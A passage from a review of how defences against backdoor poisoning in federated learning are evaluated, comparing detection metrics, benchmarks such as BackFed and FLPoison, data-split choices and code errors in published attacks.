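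### Scoring defences that only change weights

FoolsGold only lowers clients' weights, so Li and Dai count a client as detected if its weight is below 0.5, as do Abacha and colleagues. The evaluators added this cut-off, and the server doesn't use it when combining updates.

A tiny change in weight can move TPR from 100% to 0% if it crosses the cut-off. Suppose four of 20 clients are malicious and every honest client has a weight of 1. If each attacker has a weight of 0.49, TPR is 100% and the attackers have 10.9% of the total weight. If each has a weight of 0.51, TPR is 0% and they have 11.3%. Their influence is almost the same in both cases, and well below the 20% they would have without a defence.

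A better measure for such defences is the malicious share of the total weight,

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in M} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *M* is the set of malicious clients and $w_i$ is the weight of client *i*. It also works for filters that reject clients, whose weights are then 0 or 1. It needs a companion measure for honest clients, such as the average weight they lose.

In Abacha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, FoolsGold had a TPR of 62.0% and an FPR of 42.1% against the centralised attack, and a TPR of 58.0% and an FPR of 39.9% against the distributed one. Attack success was 70.4% for the centralised attack and 5.7% for the distributed one. The distributed attack was weaker even without a defence. FoolsGold may also have given the distributed attackers much lower weights, but the published rates don't show whether it did.

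SPMC also works by weighting, but Abacha and colleagues do not explain how they decided which clients it had detected. Its TPR is 1.0% and its FPR 7.2% for all three attacks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. A defence would get these rates by rejecting all 20 clients in one of the 100 rounds and a single honest client in each of the others. Identical results in nine tests suggest that the figures reflect the software or the scoring rule more than SPMC's ability to detect attackers.

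FedSurrogate also uses weights. It replaces a flagged client's most suspicious layers with those of a similar trusted client, then gives the flagged client a weight of 0.3. Clients that it suspects but then clears get a weight of 0.7. An honest client therefore loses less when FedSurrogate flags it than when FLAME rejects it. But an honest client that FedSurrogate suspects and then clears still loses 30% of its weight, and this loss does not count towards FPR. Comparing the two defences' FPRs therefore does not show which one loses more honest data.

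### The images given to BackdoorIndicator

For CIFAR-10, Li and Dai normally plant images from CIFAR-100, but they also tested other sources. *Coward* repeated part of this test and included its own filter.

| Auxiliary images | BackdoorIndicator in Li and Dai: TPR | FPR | BackdoorIndicator in *Coward*: TPR | FPR | *Coward*'s filter: TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 95.6% | 22.4% | 97.0% | 14.2% | 99.5% | 6.7% |
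| EMNIST | 93.0% | 32.3% | 98.0% | 24.0% | 99.5% | 7.3% |
| Random noise | 90.0% | 41.3% | 100% | 57.4% | 100% | 12.7% |

Using EMNIST instead of CIFAR-100 raises BackdoorIndicator's FPR by about ten points in both papers. With five runs per source, the difference in Li and Dai's test is too large to be due to chance. A varied collection of photographs gave their lowest FPR, 19.0%.

In its main comparison on CIFAR-10, *Coward* gave BackdoorIndicator EMNIST images, which its own filter also used, "for fairness". Compared with CIFAR-100 images, this raised BackdoorIndicator's FPR by about ten points and that of *Coward*'s filter by less than one. The FPR of *Coward*'s filter is 16.7 points lower than BackdoorIndicator's with EMNIST images and 7.5 points lower with CIFAR-100 images.

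The choice had the opposite effect on the CIFAR-100 task. In *Coward*'s test, BackdoorIndicator had an FPR of 34.0% with EMNIST images and 44.6% with the CIFAR-10 images that Li and Dai use for this task. These rates don't fit *Coward*'s explanation that BackdoorIndicator's results are weaker because its auxiliary images differ too much from the main task, since EMNIST's handwriting is less like the photographs in CIFAR-100 than CIFAR-10's images are.

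With CIFAR-10 images, Li and Dai found an FPR of 15.8% on this task and *Coward* found 44.6%, so the source of the images also can't explain why *Coward* reports higher FPRs. The two papers use different client data and training, and *Coward* does not state which threshold it used for BackdoorIndicator here.

The number of images also affects the FPR. In Li and Dai's tests, BackdoorIndicator's FPR was 53.2% with 100 images, 23.5% with 200 and 22.4% with 800. *Coward*'s filter had an FPR of 23.7% with 200 images and 4.2% with 1,000. If both papers had allowed only 200 images, the filters would have looked almost equally prone to false alarms, although the data were more uneven in Li and Dai's tests.

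### The same data for all, or each defence as designed

Giving every defence the same data prevents one from scoring higher just because it had more or better images. It also shows how the defences compare for a server that has only those images. But a shared dataset can suit one method and handicap another, and the person who chooses it usually knows their own method best, so the choice may favour that method.

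Testing each defence as its designers recommend shows what results an operator would get by following their instructions, but the defences may then need very different resources. Kim and colleagues show how large the effect can be with MASA, an earlier filter that also trains clients' models to do worse on clean images. Average attack success against MASA on CIFAR-100 was 0.35% with 500 images from the server and 80.1% with ten. Against SURA with ten images, it was 0.53%, so SURA did much better than MASA with ten images but slightly worse than MASA with 500. Kim and colleagues report both MASA results and group the defences by how many images they use, so readers can pick the comparison that fits their situation.

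For BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10, the recommended setup seems the fairer main comparison. CIFAR-100 is public and free, so a server that can get EMNIST can get it too, and Li and Dai had already reported that EMNIST increases false alarms. To its credit, *Coward* publishes the results for the other sources. Its filter has a lower FPR than BackdoorIndicator with every source on every dataset, so it would still lead on CIFAR-10 under the recommended setup, but by less.

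*Coward*'s lead over BackdoorIndicator also depends on the thresholds. With CIFAR-100 images, BackdoorIndicator had a TPR of 97.0% at an FPR of 14.2%. At its strictest threshold, *Coward*'s filter had a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 13.9%. The TPRs therefore differ by only three points when the FPRs are nearly equal. The main advantage of *Coward*'s filter is that its FPR can drop to 2.6% without any loss of TPR. A threshold sweep for BackdoorIndicator would show whether its FPR can also drop without lowering its TPR.

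### What remains when leakage is removed

A server can also receive information it would not have in practice, which is known as leakage. *When Does Trust Help?* tests defences for federated intrusion detection with several kinds of leakage removed. It rescales the network traffic measurements using only training data, because including test data would leak information about the test into training. It also keeps the server's trusted dataset separate from the clients' data and gives the defences no information about what the attacker's trigger looks like.

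The last of these makes a large difference. When RepGuard could check clients' models with the attacker's exact trigger, attack success fell from 49% to 12%. The paper concludes that earlier near-zero results for this family of defences relied on knowing the trigger. Its experiment shows that knowing the trigger would be enough to produce very low attack success, but not that every earlier study used that knowledge. The paper also gives no results with the other two kinds of leakage left in, so their effect is unknown.

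The three datasets are CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (13 classes of traffic), NF-ToN-IoT (seven) and NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 (ten). Two of the ten clients are normally malicious. The table shows attack success on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, averaged over six seeds.

| Defence | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| FLTrust | 86% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| RepGuard | 48% | 64% | 58% | 94% |

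At α = 0.1, RepGuard roughly halved attack success, while FLTrust reduced it only a little. A paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.008 for the difference between them, but a Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranks of the differences, gives 0.06. With six seeds, the Wilcoxon test gives this value when five seeds favour RepGuard and the sixth slightly favours FLTrust. After the first three seeds, RepGuard's figure was 36%. Its advantage nearly disappears on even data, so the most uneven setting was not the hardest for this defence.

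RepGuard also has a quota. It normally keeps six of the ten clients, so with two attackers its FPR is at least 25%. The study does not report TPR or FPR. RepGuard also mixes an update trained on the server's own data into the average, so rejecting clients may not be the main reason it succeeds. In a separate test, removing this update raised attack success from 49% to 71%.

All the results in the table are for a trigger of size 1. The trigger adds a fixed amount to some of the rescaled measurements, so size 1 should shift them by one standard deviation. On this dataset, whether any defence helped depended largely on the trigger's size. FLTrust and RepGuard helped at size 0.5 but not at size 2 or above. In a harsher test at size 5, attack success was 95% without a defence, 93% with FLTrust and 97% with RepGuard.

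NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 is an exception. On this dataset, a trigger of size 5 succeeded 99.9% of the time without a defence, but only 58.6% of the time with FLTrust and 57.0% with RepGuard. About 96% of the dataset's traffic is harmless and some attack types have fewer than 100 examples, which may affect how easily a model learns the backdoor. The study varied trigger size systematically only on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Doing the same on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 would show whether the defences fail there too once the trigger is large enough.

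## Fair comparison: a review of fifty defence papers and two shared benchmarks

Two defences can be ranked fairly only if they were tested in the same way, but almost every paper on federated backdoors uses its own test setup. In response, some researchers have surveyed how the field tests its defences. Others have built shared benchmarks, which are software packages that run many attacks and defences under common settings.

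### Six pitfalls in fifty papers

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 papers on defences against poisoning, the family of attacks that includes backdoors. It describes the papers as top-tier but gives no rule for choosing them. The review grew out of a workshop paper, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023), which covered 50 works from the previous five years. Both focus on untargeted attacks, which try to ruin a model's accuracy on all inputs, although about a third of the papers in the 2025 list test a backdoor.

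| Pitfall | How common it is among the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| Datasets that are too easy | about 30% use only MNIST |
| Even client data | about 50% use IID data |
| Slow training | about 40% use FedSGD, where a client computes one gradient per round |
| Small federations only | 76% never test a large pool from which few clients take part per round |
| Weak attacks | about 40% use only simple ones, such as random noise or swapped labels |
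| Averages over all clients | 96% report no results for individual clients |

The figure for MNIST seems too high. The review's own list gives MNIST as the only dataset for six of the 50 papers (12%). In 2023, Khan and colleagues had worded the finding differently, writing that 30% of the works based most of their conclusions on MNIST alone, which would include papers that also used other datasets. The list better supports the figure for even data, since 22 papers used IID data and 20 of those used nothing else. Only nine used a Dirichlet split, and 11 used data that came already divided among real users.

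### Three defences tested again

Khan and colleagues retested three defences to find out how much these choices matter, usually with 20% of the clients malicious. The defences were the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. The trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for each parameter, drops the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. FedRecover repairs a model after an attack by replaying the training without the malicious clients, mostly using estimates of what the remaining clients would have sent.

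| Defence | On an easy dataset | On harder ones |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | MNIST: the attack lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 96.7% | FEMNIST: from 82% to 65%; CIFAR-10: from 82% to 50% |
| FedRecover | MNIST: ends 1 point below the original accuracy | FEMNIST: 11 points below; CIFAR-10: 19 points below |
| FLDetector | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST: TPR 100%, FPR 0% | FEMNIST: TPR 0%, FPR 0% |

On FEMNIST, FLDetector accepted every client. Khan and colleagues list this result under easy datasets, but their explanation is about how the data are distributed. They say that varied handwriting spreads out the honest updates, which makes malicious ones harder to distinguish. They had also added slight noise to the images or labels and did not rerun the test without it, so it is hard to tell whether the handwriting or the noise made the filter fail. Shuffling the FEMNIST images among the clients would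 remove the handwriting differences between them while keeping the task equally hard.

They then designed an attack specifically for FLDetector, in which each malicious client sends roughly the update the filter predicts plus a small harmful change. The results depended heavily on the training algorithm. The table shows the results when 20% of clients are malicious.

| Dataset | FedSGD: TPR | FPR | FedAvg: TPR | FPR |
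|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 45% | 0% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70% | 62% | 0% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67% | 35% | 33% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Khan and colleagues recommend the faster algorithm, FedAvg, in which clients train for one or more full passes over their data before reporting back. It made the trimmed mean more robust because the model converged before the attackers could do much damage. It also lowered FLDetector's true-positive and false-positive rates, and on Fashion-MNIST FLDetector went from catching most attackers to catching none. Correcting a pitfall can therefore make one defence look better and another worse.

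Detection errors also affect any method that relies on the detector. FedRecover, for example, requires the malicious clients to be identified first. When Khan and colleagues simulated a detector with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30%, the recovered model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 82% without an attack.

Their test of a large federation is harder to apply to backdoors. It used posts by about 340,000 Stack Overflow users, with 50 users per round and no defence. The untargeted attack had no effect when fewer than 5% of the users were malicious, and even 5% would mean about 17,000 hijacked accounts. But an untargeted attack has to overcome the honest majority on every input, while a backdoor only has to add a behaviour that honest data rarely contradict. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Lian, Zeng and Wang, four malicious clients among 100 backdoored nine of ten undefended models.

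### Two ways to make data uneven

The pitfall about data distribution also covers how uneven data is produced. Khan and colleagues compared two common methods and found that one produces data that is much easier for a defence to handle.

The first is the Dirichlet split. The second, called FCJ, sorts the clients into as many groups as there are classes. It gives a share *b* of each class to that class's own group and divides the rest equally among the other groups. It then distributes each group's images at random among the group's clients. With ten classes, *b* = 0.1 gives even data and *b* = 0.9 gives clients that hold mostly one class.

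In an FCJ split with 100 clients, each client has the same mix of classes and about the same number of images as nine others. In a Dirichlet split, no two clients match this closely, and clients differ in how many images and classes they hold. Khan and colleagues show that the Dirichlet split is more like real federated datasets in both respects.

The two settings, *b* and α, are not on the same scale. One way to compare them is the chance that two images from the same client belong to the same class. For an FCJ split with *C* classes, this is

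$$b^2 + \frac{(1-b)^2}{C-1}$$

The table puts this next to the results for the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST.

| Split | Chance of the same class | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCJ, *b* = 0.1 | 10% | 89% | 84% | 5 points |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 25% | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| FCJ, *b* = 0.9 | 81% | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 55% | 86% | 59% | 27 points |

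The attack did only a third as much damage on the FCJ split at *b* = 0.9 as on the Dirichlet split at α = 0.1, even though the FCJ split concentrates classes more. A stronger attack lowered accuracy at α = 0.1 further, to 51%. The mix of classes alone therefore does not determine how hard a split is to defend. Khan and colleagues suggest that the twins explain the difference, because they keep honest updates closer together and so make a malicious one harder to hide. The unequal amounts of data in a Dirichlet split could also be responsible. Testing a Dirichlet split that gives every client the same number of images would help to separate the two explanations.

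The choice of split may also favour some filters over others. FoolsGold treats similar updates as suspicious, so honest clients that send similar updates should hurt it but help filters that reject outliers. According to the review's list, the papers that introduced FLTrust and FLDetector both used FCJ splits, and the FLDetector paper also used naturally divided data. Ye and colleagues later used other splits and found that FLTrust failed in most settings and FLDetector failed at α = 0.1. The gentler FCJ split might partly explain why the original results were better.

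The experiment has a gap in detection rates because the trimmed mean and FedRecover do not reject clients, so they have no TPR or FPR. FLDetector does reject clients, but Khan and colleagues left it out of this comparison because its designers had already tested it at different levels of data unevenness.

### Settings that do not match

*BackFed*, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, deals specifically with backdoors. In its survey of earlier work, one study used α = 0.2, three used 0.5 and three used 0.9. With ten classes, the chance that two of a client's images share a class is about 40% at α = 0.2, 25% at 0.5 and 19% at 0.9, compared with 10% for even data. Papers that all describe their data as non-IID can therefore differ considerably in how uneven those data are.

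Studies also differ in when attackers take part. In some, the attackers appear in a single round and enlarge their updates to compensate. In others, an attacker appears at fixed intervals, or all attackers appear in every round for a while. Dao and colleagues had the server pick clients at random, with malicious clients attacking whenever they were picked. They also tested the single-round attack, and the defences ranked differently under the two schedules when compared by attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with a fixed pixel pattern as the trigger.

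| Defence | Random participation | One round, enlarged updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Limit on update length | 48.9% | 0.0% |

Enlarged updates are easy to shorten or trim away, but they are also close to one another, which causes Krum to choose one of them. A paper that tested only one of the schedules could correctly report Krum as either the best or the worst of these defences, depending on the schedule.

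The schedule matters for the distributed attack (DBA) too. In the paper that introduced DBA, all the attackers took part in the same round, so the model was trained on every piece of the trigger at once. Dao and colleagues found that, with random participation, DBA was weaker than an ordinary attack with the same number of trigger pixels. Without a defence, DBA succeeded 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and only 0.2% of the time on FEMNIST, so any defence would appear to stop it in that FEMNIST setup.

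Most papers ignore whether the attackers share their training data, which can affect both the attack and its detection. Neurotoxin and Chameleon both worked better when the attackers shared data. According to Dao and colleagues, attackers with different data push the model in different directions, and each picks different parameters in which to hide the backdoor. Shared data should also make the malicious updates more alike, which would help FoolsGold find them.

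### Errors in the code

Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in the published code. Most attacks added the trigger after the images had been normalised (rescaled for the network), although a real attacker can only change the image itself. The code for A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger, allowed pixel values between −2 and 2 when valid ones lie between 0 and 1. Fixing this made the attack significantly weaker. The Neurotoxin code used the same poisoned images for training and testing, so a model could score well by memorising them.

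In the version of *BackFed* for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Dao and colleagues conclude that such bugs inflated the reported performance of several attacks. A defence tested against the faulty version of an attack may have faced a stronger attack than any real attacker could carry out, so its results may be too pessimistic.

The 3DFed code includes a version of the DeepSight filter that miscalculates the distances between clusters, which badly weakens its ability to detect malicious updates. Wan and colleagues found that DeepSight never caught a 3DFed attacker. The error may have contributed to this result if they used that version.

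Dao and colleagues do not give figures before and after each correction, so the size of these effects is mostly unknown. They acknowledge that their own code may also contain errors. A shared codebase makes errors easier to find because more people use it, but an unnoticed error will affect every comparison made with that code.

### What BackFed found about filters

The standard setup for CIFAR-10 has 100 clients, ten per round and α = 0.5. An attacker controls 10% of the clients, each with its own data, and poisons 20 of every 64 images. Training runs normally for 2,000 rounds and then for 300 with the defence switched on, before an attack that lasts another 300. *BackFed* also includes datasets with natural divisions: FEMNIST with 3,550 writers, tweets from 660,120 users and Reddit comments from 83,293. Dao and colleagues tested filters on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, but in their language tests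 they only attacked an undefended server.

For the filters, they report TPR and precision in rounds with an attacker, and FPR in rounds without one. The FPR during the attack is missing, but it follows from the other two. With *P* for precision and π for the malicious share of a round,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\text{TPR}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

With random draws, π averages about 15% in the rounds that have an attacker. The table shows the results for a fixed pixel pattern on CIFAR-10.

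| Filter | TPR | Precision | FPR during attack (calculated) | FPR without attackers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 58.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 3% | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 26.3% | 18% | 7.7% | 39.0% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 40.0% | 5% | 5% | 51.9% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 25% | 25.6% | 68.2% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 10.7% | 98% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
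| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 47% | 39.3% | 84.2% |

With no attackers, FLAME's FPR is almost exactly the 40% expected from its quota, so it seems to reject four honest clients per round.

BackdoorIndicator's low precision suggested that it rejected nearly every client, and the last rates show that it did so even without an attack. During the attack, it was more likely to reject an honest client than a malicious one, and by this calculation most of the few updates it accepted were malicious. That would explain why the attack succeeded more often with BackdoorIndicator than without a defence. Its threshold probably did not suit this setup, since its FPR was 99% here and it does far better in Li and Dai's tests.

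Dao and colleagues call Multi-Krum the best detector, but they gave it the number of attackers in each round, and it rejected exactly that many clients. This is why its TPR equals its precision and its FPR is zero when there are no attackers. No real server has this information, and none of the other filters received it. In Li and Dai's tests, where Multi-Krum did not have this information, its TPR ranged from 0% to 100%.

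The ranking of the defences also changed on FEMNIST, even though Multi-Krum was again given the number of attackers. Its TPR for the fixed pattern fell to 26.3%, while DeepSight's rose to 93.7% and FLAME's to 69.4%. DeepSight's precision was 58.1%, which corresponds to an FPR of about 8%. The natural division of the data could explain the change, but the FEMNIST tests also used a smaller network, 30 clients per round and more classes. *BackFed* lists robustness to different levels of unevenness as a criterion for defences, but the 2025 version doesn't compare results across values of α, which would have been a better test of the effect of uneven data.

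On CIFAR-10, FLDetector has the same precision (40%) and TPR (20%) for all five attacks, which looks odd. These figures fit a filter that flagged the same five clients under every attack, two of them among the ten attackers. Because FLDetector relies on past updates, Khan and colleagues consider it incompatible with settings where clients take part only occasionally. In *BackFed*, a client takes part in one round out of ten on average. The test shows that FLDetector does not work in this setting, but it provides little evidence of how well it would work in a group of hospitals that all take part in every round.

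### FLPoison's 2,040 settings

The other benchmark, FLPoison, has every client take part in every round. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two training algorithms and two levels of unevenness into 2,040 settings. Six of the attacks plant backdoors and account for 816 of the settings. Of the other nine, eight are untargeted and one swaps labels.

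The training algorithms are FedSGD and FedOpt. In FedOpt, clients train for longer than in FedSGD, and the server applies its own learning rate to the combined update. Zhang, Liu and colleagues noticed that some researchers studying data poisoning say they use FedAvg when their descriptions or code show FedOpt with a server learning rate of 1. Readers who rely on the names can therefore think two papers used different procedures when they used the same one.

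The two levels of unevenness are IID data and a Dirichlet split with α = 0.5. Zhang, Liu and colleagues draw the mix of classes for each client and describe the partitions as balanced, which suggests that all clients hold the same amount of data. The class-by-class draws described earlier make both the amount of data and the mix of classes vary between clients. The same α can therefore produce different tests, and results from one may not apply to the other.

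Zhang, Liu and colleagues summarise what each of the 17 defences assumes about clients' data. Ten, including Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and DeepSight, assume that clients' data come from the same distribution. FoolsGold assumes that honest clients' data differ, and only six, among them FLTrust and FLAME, are meant for both cases. Testing on uneven data is fair because real data are uneven, but it takes most of these defences outside the conditions they were designed for, so a failure there does not contradict the original claims. They also note that existing defences mainly address differences in classes and in amounts of data, and that differences in features or data quality remain underexplored.

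FLPoison tests only two levels, so it cannot show where a defence starts to fail. It also does not go as low as α = 0.1, where Ye and colleagues found most of the failures in their CIFAR-10 tests with Dirichlet label skew.

### What final attack success leaves out

FLPoison reports main-task accuracy and attack success, but neither TPR nor FPR. Accuracy and attack success are a good place to start because they apply to every defence. Many of the 17 defences never reject a client, so they have no detection rates.

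Attack success alone doesn't show why a defence that rejects clients failed. In the *BackFed* results, attacks succeeded about equally often against FLAME (84.2%) and BackdoorIndicator (81.6%), but the detection rates show that the two defences failed for different reasons. FLAME missed almost nine out of ten attackers, so its measurements would have to change. BackdoorIndicator rejected nearly every client, which a different threshold might fix.

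Attack success can also be a misleading measure of detection. Against IBA, an attack that trains a small network to generate its triggers, BackdoorIndicator had a TPR of 99.3% and Multi-Krum had a TPR of 81.8%, but attack success was 100% with both. A reader who saw only the attack success would conclude that both filters let the attackers in. IBA's triggers work partly by fooling a clean model. A filter that rejects almost every update also leaves the model nearly unchanged, which should make it easier for an optimised trigger to fool.

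Even attack success depends on when researchers measure it. Dao and colleagues report both its average over the last 30 attack rounds and its highest value. They tested RLR, a defence that reverses the direction of parameter changes that too few clients agree on. The average was 11.3% but the highest value was 100%, so an operator who released the model at the wrong moment would have released a fully backdoored one.

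Adding detection rates to a benchmark would take almost no extra work, because the software already has the list of malicious clients and the server's rejections. Recording every decision in a 300-round attack with ten clients per round takes 3,000 yes-or-no entries. Anyone could then calculate TPR, FPR and precision, or count how often the filter rejected each honest client.

### What has to be equal

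In *Bkd-FedGNN*, a benchmark for graph neural networks, Liu et al. varied 13 factors across 1,725 configurations to see which ones matter. The factors included the data distribution, the number of attackers, the time of the attack and the poisoning rate. A comparison of defences has to hold factors like these constant.

Researchers should test all the defences on the same partitions and, since α alone does not determine a partition, publish a list of which image went to which client. Repeating FLPoison's full grid on five partitions would take 10,200 runs, so a smaller grid on several partitions may be a better use of the same computing time.

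Each defence should face the same malicious clients, holding the same data and taking part in the same rounds. If one defence faces an attacker with ordinary data and another faces one with very uneven data, the difference in TPR may have nothing to do with the defences.

Attack strength is harder to hold constant because it depends on many settings. These include the attacker's learning rate relative to the honest clients', the number of training passes, the share of poisoned images and the server's learning rate. Dao and colleagues found that with a higher server learning rate, the backdoor takes hold faster but also fades faster once the attack stops. An undefended run with the same settings gives a common reference point.

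Every defence should get the same tuning effort. Dao and colleagues tried to follow each defence's original settings, which treats all of them alike but favours those whose original tests resembled the benchmark. It would be fairer to set every threshold in attack-free runs, as Kim and colleagues did for SURA, with the same target FPR and number of runs for each defence. Those runs would have shown BackdoorIndicator's FPR of 99% before the comparison began.

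Finally, the server should have the same information for every defence it runs. *BackFed* rules out clean validation data on the server, yet it gives Multi-Krum the number of attackers. Results for defences that can't work without extra information should appear in a separate group. Multi-Krum could also run with a fixed guess, such as two attackers per round, so that it has no more information than the others.

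### What cannot be equal

Even with identical partitions and random seeds, two filters soon stop receiving the same updates. Once one filter rejects a client that the other accepts, their global models differ, so clients in the two runs start the next round from different models. The TPR over a whole run therefore depends both on how well the filter detects malicious clients and on how its earlier decisions changed later updates.

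Researchers could separate the two by recording all the updates from one undefended run and applying every filter to them, which would compare detection on the same updates. But the model in that run would usually contain the backdoor by the end, and a filter that had kept the backdoor out would never have received those later updates. The replay would be a useful addition to complete runs but could not replace them.

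Attacks tailored to a defence cannot be identical across defences either. Khan and colleagues recommend testing every defence against such attacks, but their attack on FLDetector uses that filter's own prediction formula, so it makes no sense against FLAME. Researchers can at least put similar effort into attacking each defence, such as by making the same number of attempts with the same knowledge of the code. If designers attack their own method briefly and a rival's thoroughly, the comparison will be misleading even if they follow all the other rules.

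Client participation poses a similar problem. FLDetector needs clients that return regularly, but in a phone network, a given phone may take part only a few times. A single standard would exclude or handicap some defences whichever pattern it used. Two standards would be fairer, one in which a few organisations take part in every round and one in which clients are drawn at random from a large pool. FLPoison and *BackFed* already cover roughly these two cases, but they use different attacks, code and measures, so nobody can compare a filter's results across them.

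### Tuning to the benchmark

One objection to fixed benchmarks is that people will design defences to suit their settings, such as the share of malicious clients. Suppose a developer knows that 10% of the clients are malicious and that the server draws ten of 100 at random each round. A filter that rejects two clients per round could then reach a TPR of about 93%, at an FPR of about 12%, if it always ranked malicious clients as the most suspicious. If 30% of the clients were malicious, the same filter could catch at most 61% of their updates.

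This danger also exists without a shared benchmark. MNIST became a common test out of habit. One attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 32 points on CIFAR-10 but only two on MNIST, so success on MNIST alone was weak evidence that a defence worked. Researchers who choose their own settings can also tune their defences to those settings, and readers have no second set of results that would reveal this.

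Benchmark maintainers can make it harder to tune a defence to the test by publishing some partitions and attacks for development and keeping others back for the final evaluation. The hidden part should vary whatever a designer might exploit, such as the share of attackers, their learning rate and α. FEMNIST suits this well because maintainers can draw a new group of writers from several thousand. Keeping attacks secret works for a shorter time, since each round of published results reveals something about them and new attacks appear anyway. Bouchiha and colleagues built BackDFL, which covers federated learning with and without a server, so that others can add attacks, defences and datasets without changing the rest of the code. This design makes old tests easier to replace, but results from a changed test can't be compared with earlier ones unless somebody reruns the old defences.

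A fixed public test is still worth having alongside the hidden one. Unlike the hidden test, it lets outsiders reproduce a result and find mistakes, as *BackFed*'s review of the attack code did. If a defence does much better on the public part than on the hidden part, the gap measures how far its designers tuned it to the benchmark.
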